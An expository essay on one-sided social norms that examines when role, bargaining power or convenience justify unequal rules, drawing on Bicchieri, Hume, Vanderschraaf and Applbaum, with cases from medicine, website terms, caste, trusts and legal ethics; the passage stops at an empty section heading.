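# One-sided norms: when role, bargaining power or convenience can justify rules that favour one party

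## What makes a norm one-sided

A social norm is an informal rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think that people ought to. Many norms apply equally to everyone, such as the rule that each person in a queue waits for those in front. Under a one-sided norm, one party has to do more than the other, gets less, or has less say over what the rule is. That party is the disfavoured side, and the other is the favoured side. Defenders of one-sided norms tend to appeal to the parties' different roles, one party's stronger bargaining position, or the convenience of having a settled rule.

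The relationship between doctor and patient is a familiar example of a norm made one-sided by role. A patient tells a doctor about drinking, old illnesses and a father's heart attack, but the doctor doesn't share similar details in return. Under *Patient Responsibilities*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US doctors, patients should be truthful and give as full a medical history as they can. Doctors have different duties. The AMA's *Patient Rights* (2022) include timely attention and information about the benefits, risks and costs of treatment, and the AMA's code of ethics (2016) also gives patients a right to confidentiality and to notice of any conflict of interest. Some clinicians do talk about themselves, though those in palliative care rarely do. Research reviewed in *Sharing “off-script”*, a study of clinicians who talked about themselves,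 suggests that this can make them seem warmer but can also pull the conversation away from the patient.

Website terms show how power can make a norm one-sided, because the company may later change them and the customer may not. *Sneak in Contracts* (Becher and Benoliel, 2021) examined 500 sign-in contracts from popular US websites and found that the vast majority let the firm change the consumer's rights and duties after the consumer had accepted them. A review in the online law journal Jotwell puts the number at 479. Only 5% to 6% of these firms promised to tell consumers that the terms had changed, and none promised to tell them what the change was.

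A one-sided norm can rest on convenience alone. For example, two neighbours meet every morning where a lane joins a road, and the driver from the lane always waits. Neither driver is more deserving or more powerful than the other. The rule is one-sided because the same person does all the waiting, but it saves them both from deciding each day who goes first.

### What counts as a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an influential definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population when enough people know of it and have a conditional preference for following it. They prefer to comply if they believe that enough other people comply (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people think they ought to comply and may reward or punish them (a normative expectation). "Enough" is deliberately vague, since one person may need to see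 nearly everyone comply and another only half.

Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist while nobody acts on it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They had a norm of returning favours, but they avoided having to follow it by mending their leaking roofs at night, so that no neighbour could offer to help.

The conditions also separate norms from mere regularities. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, but each of them would wear one whatever the others did. Moral rules are unconditional in another way. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) uses excuses to show how they differ from norms. People can reasonably excuse not paying their dues by saying that nobody else pays, but soldiers cannot excuse murdering prisoners by saying that their fellow soldiers did it too.

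Two of the opening cases fit the definition less neatly than the medical one. Bicchieri would probably call the rule at the junction a convention, because each driver mainly wants to avoid a collision and self-interest is enough to keep the rule going. It becomes a social norm once the neighbours also think that the driver from the lane has an obligation to wait, and blame one who does not. The website's clause is a formal rule backed by the courts, whereas Bicchieri reserves "social norm" for informal rules. But the practice around the clause is informal, since firms routinely reserve the right to change terms and customers hardly expect the same right.

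The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a definition of a norm from Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood that requires a significant share of the group to hold attitudes that support the rule, and a significant share to know this. Bicchieri's definition requires only beliefs about other people's attitudes, and those beliefs can be false. On Bicchieri's account, a rule that most people privately dislike can stay in force because each of them thinks the others approve. This makes it more useful than the first definition for studying rules that serve one side badly.

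A norm in this sense need not have any moral authority. Van Wietmarschen (2023), in *Stratified social norms*, illustrates this with a patient who has gout. A doctor who advises against eating organ meats points out a reason the patient already had to avoid them. A doctor who will treat the gout only for 50 guilders under the table gives the patient a reason to pay, by making treatment depend on it. A patient who promises to keep to the diet creates, at least on some views, a new reason to do so. Social norms give reasons in the first two ways, because they are evidence of what people think right and they make approval depend on compliance. Bicchieri's account does not give them the force of a promise. A customer or a patient can therefore have excellent reasons to go along with a norm that nobody could justify.

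### How norms make people unequal

Much of the writing on norms is about cooperation, and its usual examples are norms that apply equally to everyone. Van Wietmarschen uses Bicchieri's theory to describe four ways in which norms make people unequal.

Even a norm that treats everyone alike separates those who comply from those who do not, and sanctions can put the second group at a lasting disadvantage. When customers catch a shopkeeper lying, the shopkeeper loses business. Other offenders lose friends, military rank or their place in the group. Those who are expelled also lose influence, because the remaining members no longer care what an outcast does or thinks when deciding whether to follow the rule.

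Inequality also arises when different groups live under different rules. Members of a religious order may owe poverty and chastity to each other and to the order, on equal terms, while outsiders owe nothing of the kind. The reach of such rules matters a great deal. A factory's norms usually apply only during the shift, but norms of dress, diet or abstinence can apply wherever a person goes.

A single rule can also make different demands on different people. Van Wietmarschen imagines a school class in which girls wear their hair long and boys wear it short. This could be two norms, one among the girls and one among the boys, or one norm that the whole class upholds. The hair would look the same in both cases, but different people could end the rule. If long hair is a norm among the girls alone, it erodes when they stop caring about it, whatever the boys think, but if the whole class upholds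 the rule, the boys' expectations help hold the girls to it.

That difference becomes serious when the rule is oppressive. In 1936 the Indian jurist and reformer B. R. Ambedkar described what caste Hindus required of the people they treated as "Untouchable". They had to keep off the public street when a Hindu was coming, so that their shadow would not pollute him, and wear a black thread on the wrist or neck as a warning. In Poona they had to carry a broom tied to the waist to sweep away the dust they had trodden on. Van Wietmarschen says that one can imagine caste as a set of social norms, with the whole society upholding rules that burden part of it, but he does not claim that this is in fact the best way to understand caste.

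Such a norm can survive the open opposition of the people it burdens. Suppose that a society has 100 members, that each will comply if at least 70 others seem to comply and approve, and that the burdened group has 20 members. Even if all 20 reject the rule and everybody knows it, the other 80 are enough to keep the expectations that sustain it in place, and any of the 20 who disobey still face punishment. Van Wietmarschen argues that in such a case it is fair to say that the Hindu population oppresses the minority, and not merely that society as a whole does.

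The example also does not fit the definition well. If a rule constrains only the minority, the majority complies whatever it does, so the belief that most people comply is trivially true. The minority follows the rule only because it believes that others demand obedience and will enforce it, and van Wietmarschen doubts that "social norm" is still the right name. Bicchieri likewise notes that when one group imposes a norm on another, most members of the target group conform out of fear or for a reward. Widespread compliance is therefore poor evidence that the disfavoured side agrees to the terms.

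The remaining source of inequality is influence. Van Wietmarschen imagines 21 diners at the court of Henry VIII who all follow a rule to use a fork. Each diner will follow the rule if the people who seem to follow and approve of it have a combined weight of at least 50. The king has a weight of 11, the two diners next to him 10 each, the next two 9 each, and so on down the table to 1. The king and the five diners nearest to him have a combined weight of 57, so they can sustain the rule by themselves. The thirteen diners at the far end are a clear majority, but they can't sustain it by themselves because their combined weight is only 49.

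In real communities, some people have more say over norms than others. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless discusses Bicchieri's example of a new mother in Sierra Leone who may have become convinced that colostrum, the first milk, is good for her baby, but still not feed it to the child because her mother-in-law and the village's elder women disapprove. Lawless objects that Bicchieri's theory takes the older women's authority for granted. If young mothers in general defer to their mothers-in-law, some earlier norm has presumably given mothers-in-law that standing, and a theory built on individual preferences does not explain it. The objection is reasonable, and it suggests that unequal say over one norm often results from another norm.

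### Demands, benefits and say

Someone who calls a norm unfair may mean that it requires more of one side, that one side does worse under it, or that one side has less control over it. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others.

Demands can differ without being unequal. The rule about hair requires different things of girls and boys, but not obviously more of either. A rule that only women must cover their heads plainly requires more of women. A norm that sends boys to school and keeps girls at home is harder to classify. If it leaves both with equally few options, as it may, it is about equally demanding of both. The girls are still worse off, because without an education they lose income and the chance to develop their abilities.

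Identical demands can also have unequal effects. A vow of chastity is a far greater burden for some members of a religious order than for others. At the king's table, everyone is expected to use a fork and nobody need suffer from doing so, but a few diners largely decide whether the rule survives.

Under the medical norm, the patient has to reveal much more than the doctor, but the patient also gains most from this, since a doctor who lacks the history may choose the wrong treatment. The norm therefore disfavours the patient in what it demands, but probably not in the benefits it brings. Patients also had less say than doctors, because a doctors' association wrote down the duties of both parties. The website's terms are one-sided mainly because of who controls them. The firm may never use its right to change the terms, or may use it to improve them, but the customer will still have had no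 part in the decision. The two neighbours could have an equal say over the rule at the junction, and one of them would still do all the waiting.

A norm that is unequal in any of these respects is not necessarily wrong. Van Wietmarschen expects unequal norms to be objectionable, if at all, under different conditions and for different reasons.

### Better off than what?

Whether a norm benefits a party depends on the baseline, which is the situation that party's position is compared with. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and the surplus is how much more the parties get in total by cooperating than by not cooperating. The baseline may be the disagreement point, but it need not be. A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

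A small game in *The Rules We Live By* illustrates these terms. Two people want to spend the day together, but one prefers opera and the other prefers golf. If they both play golf, the opera lover gets 1 and the golfer gets 2; if they both go to the opera, the figures are reversed; if they go separate ways, each gets 0. The disagreement point is therefore 0 for each. If the figures are sums of money, they can be added, and the surplus is 3 whichever outing they choose.

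Suppose the norm is always golf. This is a Pareto improvement on going separate ways, and the opera lover gains 1. But the opera lover loses 1 compared with always going to the opera, and 0.5 compared with taking turns, which would give each person an average of 1.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions taking turns as a rule for games of this kind. Similarly, the driver from the lane is better off than with no rule but worse off than if the neighbours alternated.

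Once golf is the norm, switching to opera or to taking turns is not a Pareto improvement, because the golfer would lose. A test that allows only changes that hurt nobody can therefore justify introducing a one-sided norm where there was none, but not replacing it with a more equal one.

To judge whether a norm must benefit both sides, we therefore need to decide what each side's position should be compared with, and whether a norm that fails the comparison can be justified in some other way. Even a norm that benefits both sides may be exploitative. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of another party, and a party can be exploited even if it consents and ends up better off. The website's customer gets a service, and the driver from the lane gets to work without a collision, but those gains alone do not settle whether the difference in terms is justified or exploitative.

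## Whether a norm must benefit everyone it binds

The driver from the lane waits every morning, but at least gets to work without a collision. Other norms may give the people they disfavour nothing, and it is natural to think that such a norm does not bind them. An old argument for this view is that norms restrain people from doing what would serve them best, and a person has reason to accept a restraint only if accepting it leaves that person better off.

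Philosophers who build a theory of justice on this argument call it justice as mutual advantage. They hold that rules are just when every party is better off under them than with no agreement. Much of the theory draws on the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that property arises because people mostly favour themselves and their friends, and because goods are scarce and easy to take. Each person sees that they benefit from leaving other people's goods alone if others do the same. The rule develops gradually as people learn what trouble it causes to break it. They don't need to promise to follow it, just as two men can row a boat together without promising to.

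### Testing the argument

It is roughly true that norms restrain self-interest, but Hume thought a rule of property checks only the "heedless and impetuous movement" of greed, since people end up with more when everyone's possessions are safe. Some norms restrain very little, because drivers at the junction want to avoid a crash anyway. Eriksson (2022) points out in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that restraint also takes different forms. Farmers who help with each other's harvests contribute work, while two musicians who disturb each other contribute by keeping quiet when the other practises.

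The claim that only a gain can give someone a reason to accept restraint is much more doubtful. A person can gain from obeying an existing norm without gaining from the norm's existence. The people who had to carry brooms in Poona gained from obeying, because they avoided punishment, but they would have been far better off without the norm. The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, draws a related distinction using the British rule of driving on the left. We can ask whether everyone prefers this rule to having no rule, or whether each person who keeps left wants every other driver to keep left too. Only the comparison with having no rule shows whether the norm benefits the people it binds.

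People also have reasons to accept restraint that do not depend on gain. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, argues that someone who can easily save a stranger from drowning must do so, even if the stranger would not do the same in return. A defender of mutual advantage can reply that concern for others is one of a person's interests, so a parent who loves a child gains from looking after it. Peter Vanderschraaf, the theory's leading recent defender, leaves room for this reply because he does not presuppose that people have only egoistic preferences (Van Schoelandt 2022, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*). But a parent who feels nothing for a child gains nothing from caring for it. The reply therefore implies that this parent has no duty to care for the child, even though such a child most needs that duty.

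The conclusion also goes further than its premises. If a person gains nothing from a norm, we can predict that they will break it when nobody is looking. It does not follow that others have no right to expect compliance. A landowner with armed guards may gain nothing from a norm against beating trespassers, but that is hardly a reason to exempt the landowner.

### How the answer depends on the comparison

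Sugden models a practice from British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for a colleague who was too sick to work. Suppose ten workers do this, each is sick one week in ten, and the other nine then give 1 each. A sick worker has no wage, so each unit is worth 3 to them.

Each gift is a loss when judged alone, since the giver loses 1 and gets nothing back that week. But over ten weeks, each worker gives 9 and receives help worth 27, a gain of 18. Real luck is less even, and a worker who stays healthy for forty years pays every time and never draws on the fund. That worker gained only in expectation, like someone who insures a house that never burns down. Most insurance would fail a test that required a norm to leave everyone better off in the end. The fund passes if the test requires only that everyone can expect to gain when they join.

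Hume judges the whole scheme of rules. People may impoverish themselves by a single honest act, but "every individual person must find himself a gainer, on balancing the account". He compares the scheme with the collapse of society, which he thinks infinitely worse than the worst position anyone could have within it. Almost any norm passes that test if we judge it together with all the others. Even untouchability would pass if the only alternative were the end of society. But a society can keep its rules of property and drop the rule that made untouchables carry brooms, and the people who carried them were worse off than they would have been without that rule.

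Using the present norm as the baseline is no better. It would protect untouchability, just as it protected the golfer's favourite outing, because caste Hindus would lose the deference they were used to if untouchability ended.

Requiring a norm to leave each party as well off as their best alternative would is too strict. If one person prefers golf and the other opera, no norm could pass this test. Even taking turns would fail, since each person would do better if they always got their favourite.

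One solution is to compare each party's position with a fair arrangement. Lister reports that Samuel Freeman takes the American philosopher John Rawls to have meant benefit relative to a fair baseline when he spoke of mutual advantage. This is a sensible standard, but it requires us to decide what is fair before we can count anyone's gains.

### Hume's weaker creatures

If a norm binds people only when they gain from it, it is hard to see what they owe to those who can neither help nor harm them. In a passage of the *Enquiries* that Sugden quotes, Hume imagines a rational species that lives among humans but is so weak in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property. He thinks humans plainly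 stand in this relation to animals. He adds that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of America in the same way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in their treatment of them.

Hume's creatures might be useful to humans, for example by ploughing fields or cooking meals. Justice still does not cover them because they cannot resist, so humans can take whatever they produce without offering anything in return. Eriksson notes that people can be vulnerable either because they cannot add to the surplus or because they pose no threat to anyone. The second is enough for Hume's creatures to lose what they produce.

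How harsh this is depends on what Hume meant by justice. Sugden argues that in the *Treatise* Hume meant only the rules about keeping possessions, transferring them by consent and honouring promises. Duties of humanity lie outside these rules but can be just as strict. Hume thought that fathers have a duty to care for their children, and that the rich have a duty to give some of their surplus to people in need. In Hume's Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes, so they did not depend on private kindness alone.

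Sugden's reading answers the charge that Hume would let the strong do as they like. But the creatures still could not demand anything as of right, as a farmer can demand back a sheep that a neighbour has taken. They could only hope that humans would be kind, and they would have no say over what kindness required.

### The vulnerability objection

Modern critics raise a similar problem for mutual advantage in general. If only those who help to create the surplus may share in it, then infants, people with advanced dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth have no claim to any of it. The critics think these people obviously do have a claim, and conclude that the theory is wrong. In 1988 Robert Goodin, whose argument Eriksson recounts, made a related point against the view that citizens may favour each other because they create a surplus together. Many workers abroad contribute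 to that surplus, while small children at home do not.

Some defenders of basing morality on mutual benefit accept that their theory leaves people out. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives moral rules from rational bargaining, wrote that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Gauthier told readers who found this intuitively wrong that they should trust the theory. That reply will persuade only someone who already believes that all reasons to be moral come from self-interest.

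*Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf 2011) tries to keep the theory without excluding anyone. The objection assumes what Vanderschraaf calls a Contribution Requirement, under which only people who contribute to the surplus may share in it, but the theory can do without this requirement. Vanderschraaf's later version, in *Strategic Justice* (2019), requires that contributors do better than they would if nobody followed the rules, and that people who break the rules lose the benefits. People who cannot contribute have not broken any rule, so the second condition does not exclude them.

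Vanderschraaf constructs the Provider-Recipient game, which Eriksson describes in detail, to show that self-interested people could live by such rules. Members of a community play it repeatedly, with no fixed last round. In each round, they are randomly paired and assigned roles. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer to a recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer, or reject it and so destroy the good for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider is free to keep everything. Ordinary members occupy each of these positions at some point.

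Members who are inactive often enough do better if providers always give away half than if providers share only with active recipients, who can retaliate, and give nothing to inactive ones. Suppose a whole good is worth 1 to the person who has it and half is worth 0.71, because the first half meets the more urgent needs. Take the case least favourable to sharing, a member who meets only inactive recipients when providing and is inactive the rest of the time. If nobody shares with inactive recipients, this member gets 1 when providing and 0 when inactive. If everybody shares, the member gets 0.71 every time. Sharing is then better for anyone who is inactive more than about 29% of the time. Vanderschraaf's threshold for this case is 0.2929, the figure we get if the value of a share is its square root.

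Members would still be tempted to accept half when inactive and keep everything when providing. To counter this, the rules distinguish innocent members from guilty ones. A provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. From then on, other providers offer that member nothing, and active recipients reject any offer the member makes, however generous. A member who can never provide can never offer too little, so they stay innocent and keep receiving half. Providers don't need to be altruistic to share with such a member, because they would lose more by refusing.

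### What the game does not settle

Eriksson accepts that the game shows how equal sharing can benefit people who contribute very different amounts. But healthy members gain from sharing with inactive people only because they will sometimes be inactive themselves, and they will never be in the position of someone disabled from birth. If they can tell who is permanently inactive, which Eriksson thinks is usually easy, they do better by sharing with everyone except those people. With the values above, a provider loses 0.29 in each meeting with a permanently inactive person and never gets it back. The threat of punishment does not solve the problem, because self-interested people would have no reason to set up a system that punished them for keeping that 0.29.

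Sugden's example of the workers' fund leads to a similar result. Suppose one of the ten workers can fall sick but can never give. Over ten weeks, each of the other nine gives 9 units and receives 8, which are worth 24, for a gain of 15. Without the tenth worker, each would give 8 and still receive help worth 24, for a gain of 16. Everyone is better off than with no fund, but the nine are worse off than they would be with a fund of their own. Sugden finds it self-evident that the relationship between the nine and the tenth is not mutually advantageous. Such funds probably began with agreements between pairs of people, and nobody looking for mutual aid would have made one with a person who could give none.

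This does not trouble Sugden. Once the fund exists, people can easily come to think that everyone who is well should give *if they can*, and it would be inhumane to turn the tenth worker away. When everyone follows the wider rule, each has an interest in keeping to it and feels obliged to do so. Sugden doubts that it matters whether we call this justice or humanity. It could matter a great deal to the tenth worker, though, if the other nine met to decide whether to save themselves 1 each, because only humanity would give them a reason to forgo the saving.

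Von Platz (2022) argues in *The silver bullet* that Vanderschraaf's game does not answer the critics' objection. The game establishes that a society run for mutual advantage can show concern for the vulnerable in some situations, but the critics hold that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all situations. Vanderschraaf claims only that self-interested people *can* agree to share equally, and the same theory also allows conventions under which they do not.

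Van Schoelandt separates three objections that critics often treat as one. If they mean that mutual advantage cannot possibly protect the vulnerable, the game is a counterexample. If they mean that nothing guarantees protection, they are right, and defenders have to argue that a conception of justice need not offer guarantees. If they mean that protection is improbable, whether they are right depends on what makes people vulnerable or makes it worthwhile to include them. People who are temporarily vulnerable have good prospects of protection. For example, everyone has to sleep, so everyone has an interest in rules that protect sleepers. People whose disabilities are permanent and easy to see are in a much weaker position.

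Van Schoelandt also notes that people can receive the benefits of justice even when others owe those benefits to someone else. A community might support a disabled child because it owes that support to the parents, who contribute to it and love the child. Eriksson points out that such protection may not outlast the parents.

Some philosophers reply that nearly everyone contributes in some way. Ramps allow people who cannot walk to work in more places, and Stephen Hawking made great contributions to physics despite severe physical disability. Eriksson agrees, but observes that this makes inclusion depend on whether others gain from it. Self-interested people would build the ramps only if the extra work were worth more to them than the ramps cost. Another reply is that vulnerable people contribute love and care to those who provide for them. Eriksson objects that some vulnerable people are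 not especially loving, and that a provider could mistreat a person whose survival depended on making the provider feel loved.

Vanderschraaf worries that without the Contribution Requirement, the theory might extend the benefits of justice too far, to embryos and some animals. This worry and Eriksson's both arise because the game shows how members can keep up a rule of sharing but doesn't settle who the members are. Someone has to decide that, and mutual advantage gives the people who decide no reason to admit anyone if they would lose more than they gain by it.

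Everyone could expect to gain from a norm if we measured the gains before people knew whether they would be born with a severe disability. Insurance against such a disability would then be worth having for everyone. But healthy adults already know they were not born with one. Asking them to choose as if they didn't know is asking them to be impartial, which means judging rules without regard to who holds which position.

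### Duties that bring no return

Some of the clearest duties burden the strong and give them little or nothing in return. Parents have to feed and protect an infant, and a community that can afford it has to care for people who will never be able to look after themselves. These norms are about as one-sided as norms can be, but few people think that they wrong the strong.

Most people benefit over a whole life from the norm that parents must care for their children, because they were once infants themselves. A defender of mutual advantage might say this is true of everyone the norm binds, but the benefit does not explain the duty. Parents have already had the benefit of their own upbringing and cannot lose it by neglecting a child. An adult whose own parents were neglectful received much less, yet has the same duty as anyone else. Lifetime benefit also cannot explain the duty to care for people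 with severe disabilities from birth, because the people who provide that care were never in that position.

Lister gives a more convincing account of when a duty depends on getting something in return. The duties not to kill, not to torture and to rescue hold whatever the other person would do, because a life or terrible suffering is at stake. Parents have duties because of a relationship that exists whether or not anyone values it. But according to Lister, the purpose of the duty to share the products of cooperation fairly is for people to recognise each other as equals, which one side cannot achieve alone. A person may therefore stop sharing with those who could do their part but refuse. People who are unable to contribute keep their claim to a fair share, because they show nobody disrespect.

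Lister's view is also open to objection, since someone who thinks undeserved inequality is bad in itself will say that one-sided sharing still does some good by reducing that inequality. But Lister's view explains the difference between a worker who will not give to the sick fund and one who cannot. Self-interest does not explain it, since both cost the other members the same.

In practice, Vanderschraaf's rule that people must contribute if they can is close to Lister's. Eriksson also finds it promising, but thinks that mutual advantage then adds little or nothing to the theory. The remaining idea is that everyone should have a share unless they refuse to take part. That seems right, and it means that the most attractive version of the theory no longer requires every contributor to gain from including everyone else.

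A norm can therefore be justified without benefiting everyone it binds, but this is much harder when the whole case for the norm is that cooperation benefits those involved. If the rule at the junction left the driver from the lane worse off than having no rule, convenience would give that driver no reason to accept it. A parent who loses sleep over a crying infant has a different reason, because the child needs care that it cannot provide for itself. Caste Hindus could point to no comparable need for the brooms and the black threads, and they placed the burden on the people least able to refuse it. Most one-sided norms, including the website's terms, do benefit both sides to some degree, and it remains open whether that is enough to justify them.

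## When a difference in role justifies different rules

When doctors defend the rule that patients disclose and doctors do not, they say that the two people are there to do different things, and seldom that doctors matter more. A role is a position with duties and permissions that apply to whoever holds it. In *King Lear*, the king denies Cordelia a share of the kingdom by declaring that he has no such daughter. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, thinks Lear was right to assume that he could not remain her father and owe her nothing.

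Doctors and referees choose their roles, but nobody chooses to be a child or a sibling. Other people impose some roles, such as "Untouchable" in a caste system or, in many families, the person who does the housework. Roles can be hard to classify because people may choose a position without choosing what comes with it. A woman may decide to become a mother and then find that her relatives, her employer and the school all assume she will stay at home when the child is ill.

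The duties of a role are not automatically moral duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of a Nazi camp commandant, whose position came with the duty to kill as many Jews as possible. Other people expected this of him, but he had no moral obligation to do it. Anyone who defends an unequal rule by pointing to a role therefore has to explain why that role's duties are morally binding.

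### Why the duties of a role might bind

The simplest explanation for a role's duties is consent. A referee, for example, owes the players impartiality because the referee took the job. The philosopher Michael Hardimon called this the standard view of role obligations, and rejected it. The strong form of the view holds that people acquire a role's duties by accepting the role, and that the duties of unchosen roles are doubtful, if they exist at all. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, thinks this version is too simple but defends a more careful one.

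Staying in a role does not by itself amount to consent. Under Simmons's conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a person must know that the situation calls for consent, know how and when to refuse, and be able to refuse without extraordinary loss. A new referee easily meets these conditions, but a daughter whose family expects her to nurse her parents does not if refusing would mean losing her family.

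Hardimon argued that an unchosen role, like the daughter's, creates duties if it is reflectively acceptable, meaning that a person who stepped back from it would judge it "meaningful, rational, or good". A son never agreed to be a son, but he may well conclude on reflection that sons ought to help their ageing parents. The encyclopedia objects that this imagined acceptance does not explain the duty. If the son judges correctly, the role binds him because it is good. If mistaken judgments also count, people brought up to approve of a degrading role would be bound by it.

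A good purpose can justify having a role with special duties without showing who has to fill it. Taxpayers' duties may plausibly come from the good that a tax system does, since it turns a vague duty to help others into a definite sum. But if some neighbours start a reading group, declare that everyone on the west side of town is a member, and require members to attend, someone who never joined has no duty to go, even though the group does no harm and its aims are good.

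That gap matters a lot when a community assigns roles by birth. Moreau describes Indigenous communities in North America in which women are born water-keepers, with a duty to keep the water pure and to bear and raise the next generation. The communities' stories connect the two tasks by presenting rivers and lakes as the blood of Mother Earth and women as her kin. Moreau thinks such stories can help create real obligations. But a duty to have children for the community's sake often fails to treat a woman's life as equal in value to other lives, and Moreau holds that in those cases it is not a moral duty.

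Some roles also give one party the right to command. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, known as the service conception, is that a command binds people when they would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by using their own judgement. A patient already has reason to get well, and a pharmacist's instructions about the dose are a better guide than guesswork. The pharmacist has no such advantage in deciding whom the patient should marry, so the authority doesn't extend to that decision.

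Critics doubt that being helpful is enough to justify authority. Hershovitz (2010) argues in *The Role of Authority* that we have to justify the whole practice in which people act as teachers, parents or chefs. This seems right, because a visiting nutritionist may know better than the parents what a child should eat but does not get to overrule them at dinner. Raz also holds that a binding command gives people a reason to set their own judgement aside. Quigley replies, in the case of the state, that people would probably do better with a habit of obeying that they can break when they see good reason to. If so, expertise justifies a good deal of deference but rarely justifies giving experts the final decision.

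### When the stronger party carries the duties

Trusts are a good test of these ideas because few legal relationships are as unequal. A man might leave money to his six-year-old daughter and name her aunt as trustee. The aunt decides how to invest the money and when to spend it. The girl has no say, and for years she will be too young to tell a bad investment from theft.

Lawyers call such a relationship fiduciary because one party has power over another's affairs and must use it for the other's benefit. Nearly all the duties fall on the aunt. She must invest carefully, keep accounts and act only in the girl's interest, and she may not buy the trust's property for herself without proper authorisation.

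English courts have long been strict about trustees profiting from their position. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have obtained the lease. The judge reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries. The rule may have been hard on an honest trustee, but a court would have struggled to tell him from one who had made little effort to persuade the landlord.

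The trustee has heavier duties because the child cannot use a customer's usual means of self-protection, such as inspecting the goods, haggling or going elsewhere. The duties replace those protections. If this explanation is right, trustees with less power should have lighter duties. This is largely the case. A trustee who only holds property and transfers it when an adult beneficiary says so has much lighter duties.

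Moreau finds the same pattern in the army. A commanding officer knows the mission and the terrain, and her soldiers have to obey her without knowing either. She therefore owes them more care than she owes a stranger, and she cannot pass this duty to someone better placed. This duty does not depend on whether the war is just, so if she decides that the war is unjust and stops fighting, she still has to lead her soldiers to safety first.

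Other roles give power to one party and burdens to another. The philosopher David Owens discusses an obligation of Italian parents to let their children live at home until marriage. Moreau points out that the two parents have different obligations. The father only has to permit the arrangement, while the mother has to clean the grown child's room, cook the child's favourite meals and be there to give advice. Moreau accepts that the mother may have a real duty, since a young adult in a society that offers little other support may depend on her. But the child's need does not justify leaving all the work to her and none to the father.

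A husband's duty to provide for his wife in a traditional patriarchal society looks more like the trustee's, since the man has the power and owes the support. But the girl with the trust fund depends on her aunt because she is six, while the wife depends on her husband because by custom she was married off before she had much education and then kept from paid work. Given that she is dependent, he ought to support her, but that doesn't justify the customs that made her so.

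### Permission to harm outsiders

A trustee's loyalty raises a different problem for people outside the trust. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) imagines two countries. The people of Badland sell each other worthless paintings, dump poison near each other's homes and avoid paying their debts, for their own gain. In Roland, everyone is a trustee for somebody else and does the same things on that person's behalf. The people of Roland are proud of their professional virtue, but their victims are no better off than Badland's.

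A professional's promise to serve a client does not seem enough to justify wronging others on the client's behalf, since a contract killer has also made a promise. Professionals might instead describe what they do in other terms. For example, a lawyer who deliberately leads a jury to believe something false may call it zealous advocacy. Applbaum answers that the lawyer is still deceiving people, whatever else the act is called. He concludes that roles ordinarily cannot permit what would otherwise be wrong.

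Lawyers often reply that a court reaches better verdicts when each side makes the best case it can than when every lawyer privately decides who deserves to win. Applbaum wants evidence that the contest works this way, and also a reason why it permits a particular lawyer to do a particular thing. A society may benefit from many conflicting opinions, but that does not entitle anyone to spread an opinion they believe to be false.

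Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, examines the reply through the case of Robert Garrow, who was facing a murder charge in New York State in 1973. Garrow told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had also killed two teenagers, and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers found the bodies and kept the secret for months, even when the victims' parents begged Armani for information. If they had simply weighed up everything at stake, they would probably have sent the police an anonymous tip, because it would have ended the parents' uncertainty and would hardly have destroyed public trust in lawyers.

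Russell is inclined to think they were nevertheless obliged to keep silent. On this view, a legitimate role removes some reasons from a person's decision and leaves others in force. An example of Raz's shows that a role can't remove every reason. A soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van may have to obey even if he thinks the order mistaken, but he must refuse an order to torture the tradesman.

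A role that excludes some considerations is easiest to accept when somebody else takes care of them. In 2007 Linda Keen, Canada's nuclear safety regulator, kept a reactor shut because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The closure caused a shortage of isotopes for scans and cancer treatment, but Keen held that her office allowed her to consider only safety. Parliament could consider both safety and the shortage, and it voted to restart the reactor. Nobody else could help the parents in New York, because only Garrow and his lawyers knew where the bodies were.

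The case for the lawyers' silence must therefore rest on what an accused person needs. Someone who faces prison can't get a proper defence unless they can speak freely to a lawyer. As with the trust, the party with more power has more duties, and American law requires more disclosure from the prosecution than from the defence. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors have had to give the defence important evidence that favours the accused, while defence lawyers need not volunteer evidence of guilt.

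This argument does not apply to the tobacco lobbyist, Russell's third example, because a cigarette company seeking friendlier laws is not in a prisoner's position. Russell thinks the lobbyist acts within his rights when he misleads audiences without quite lying, but deserves criticism because his job permits these tricks without requiring them. Russell's view may be too generous to the lobbyist. If the defence lawyer's permission comes from the needs of the accused, then Applbaum is right that the role alone does not grant it, and the lobbyist has to show a comparable need.

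### What insiders gain and outsiders lose

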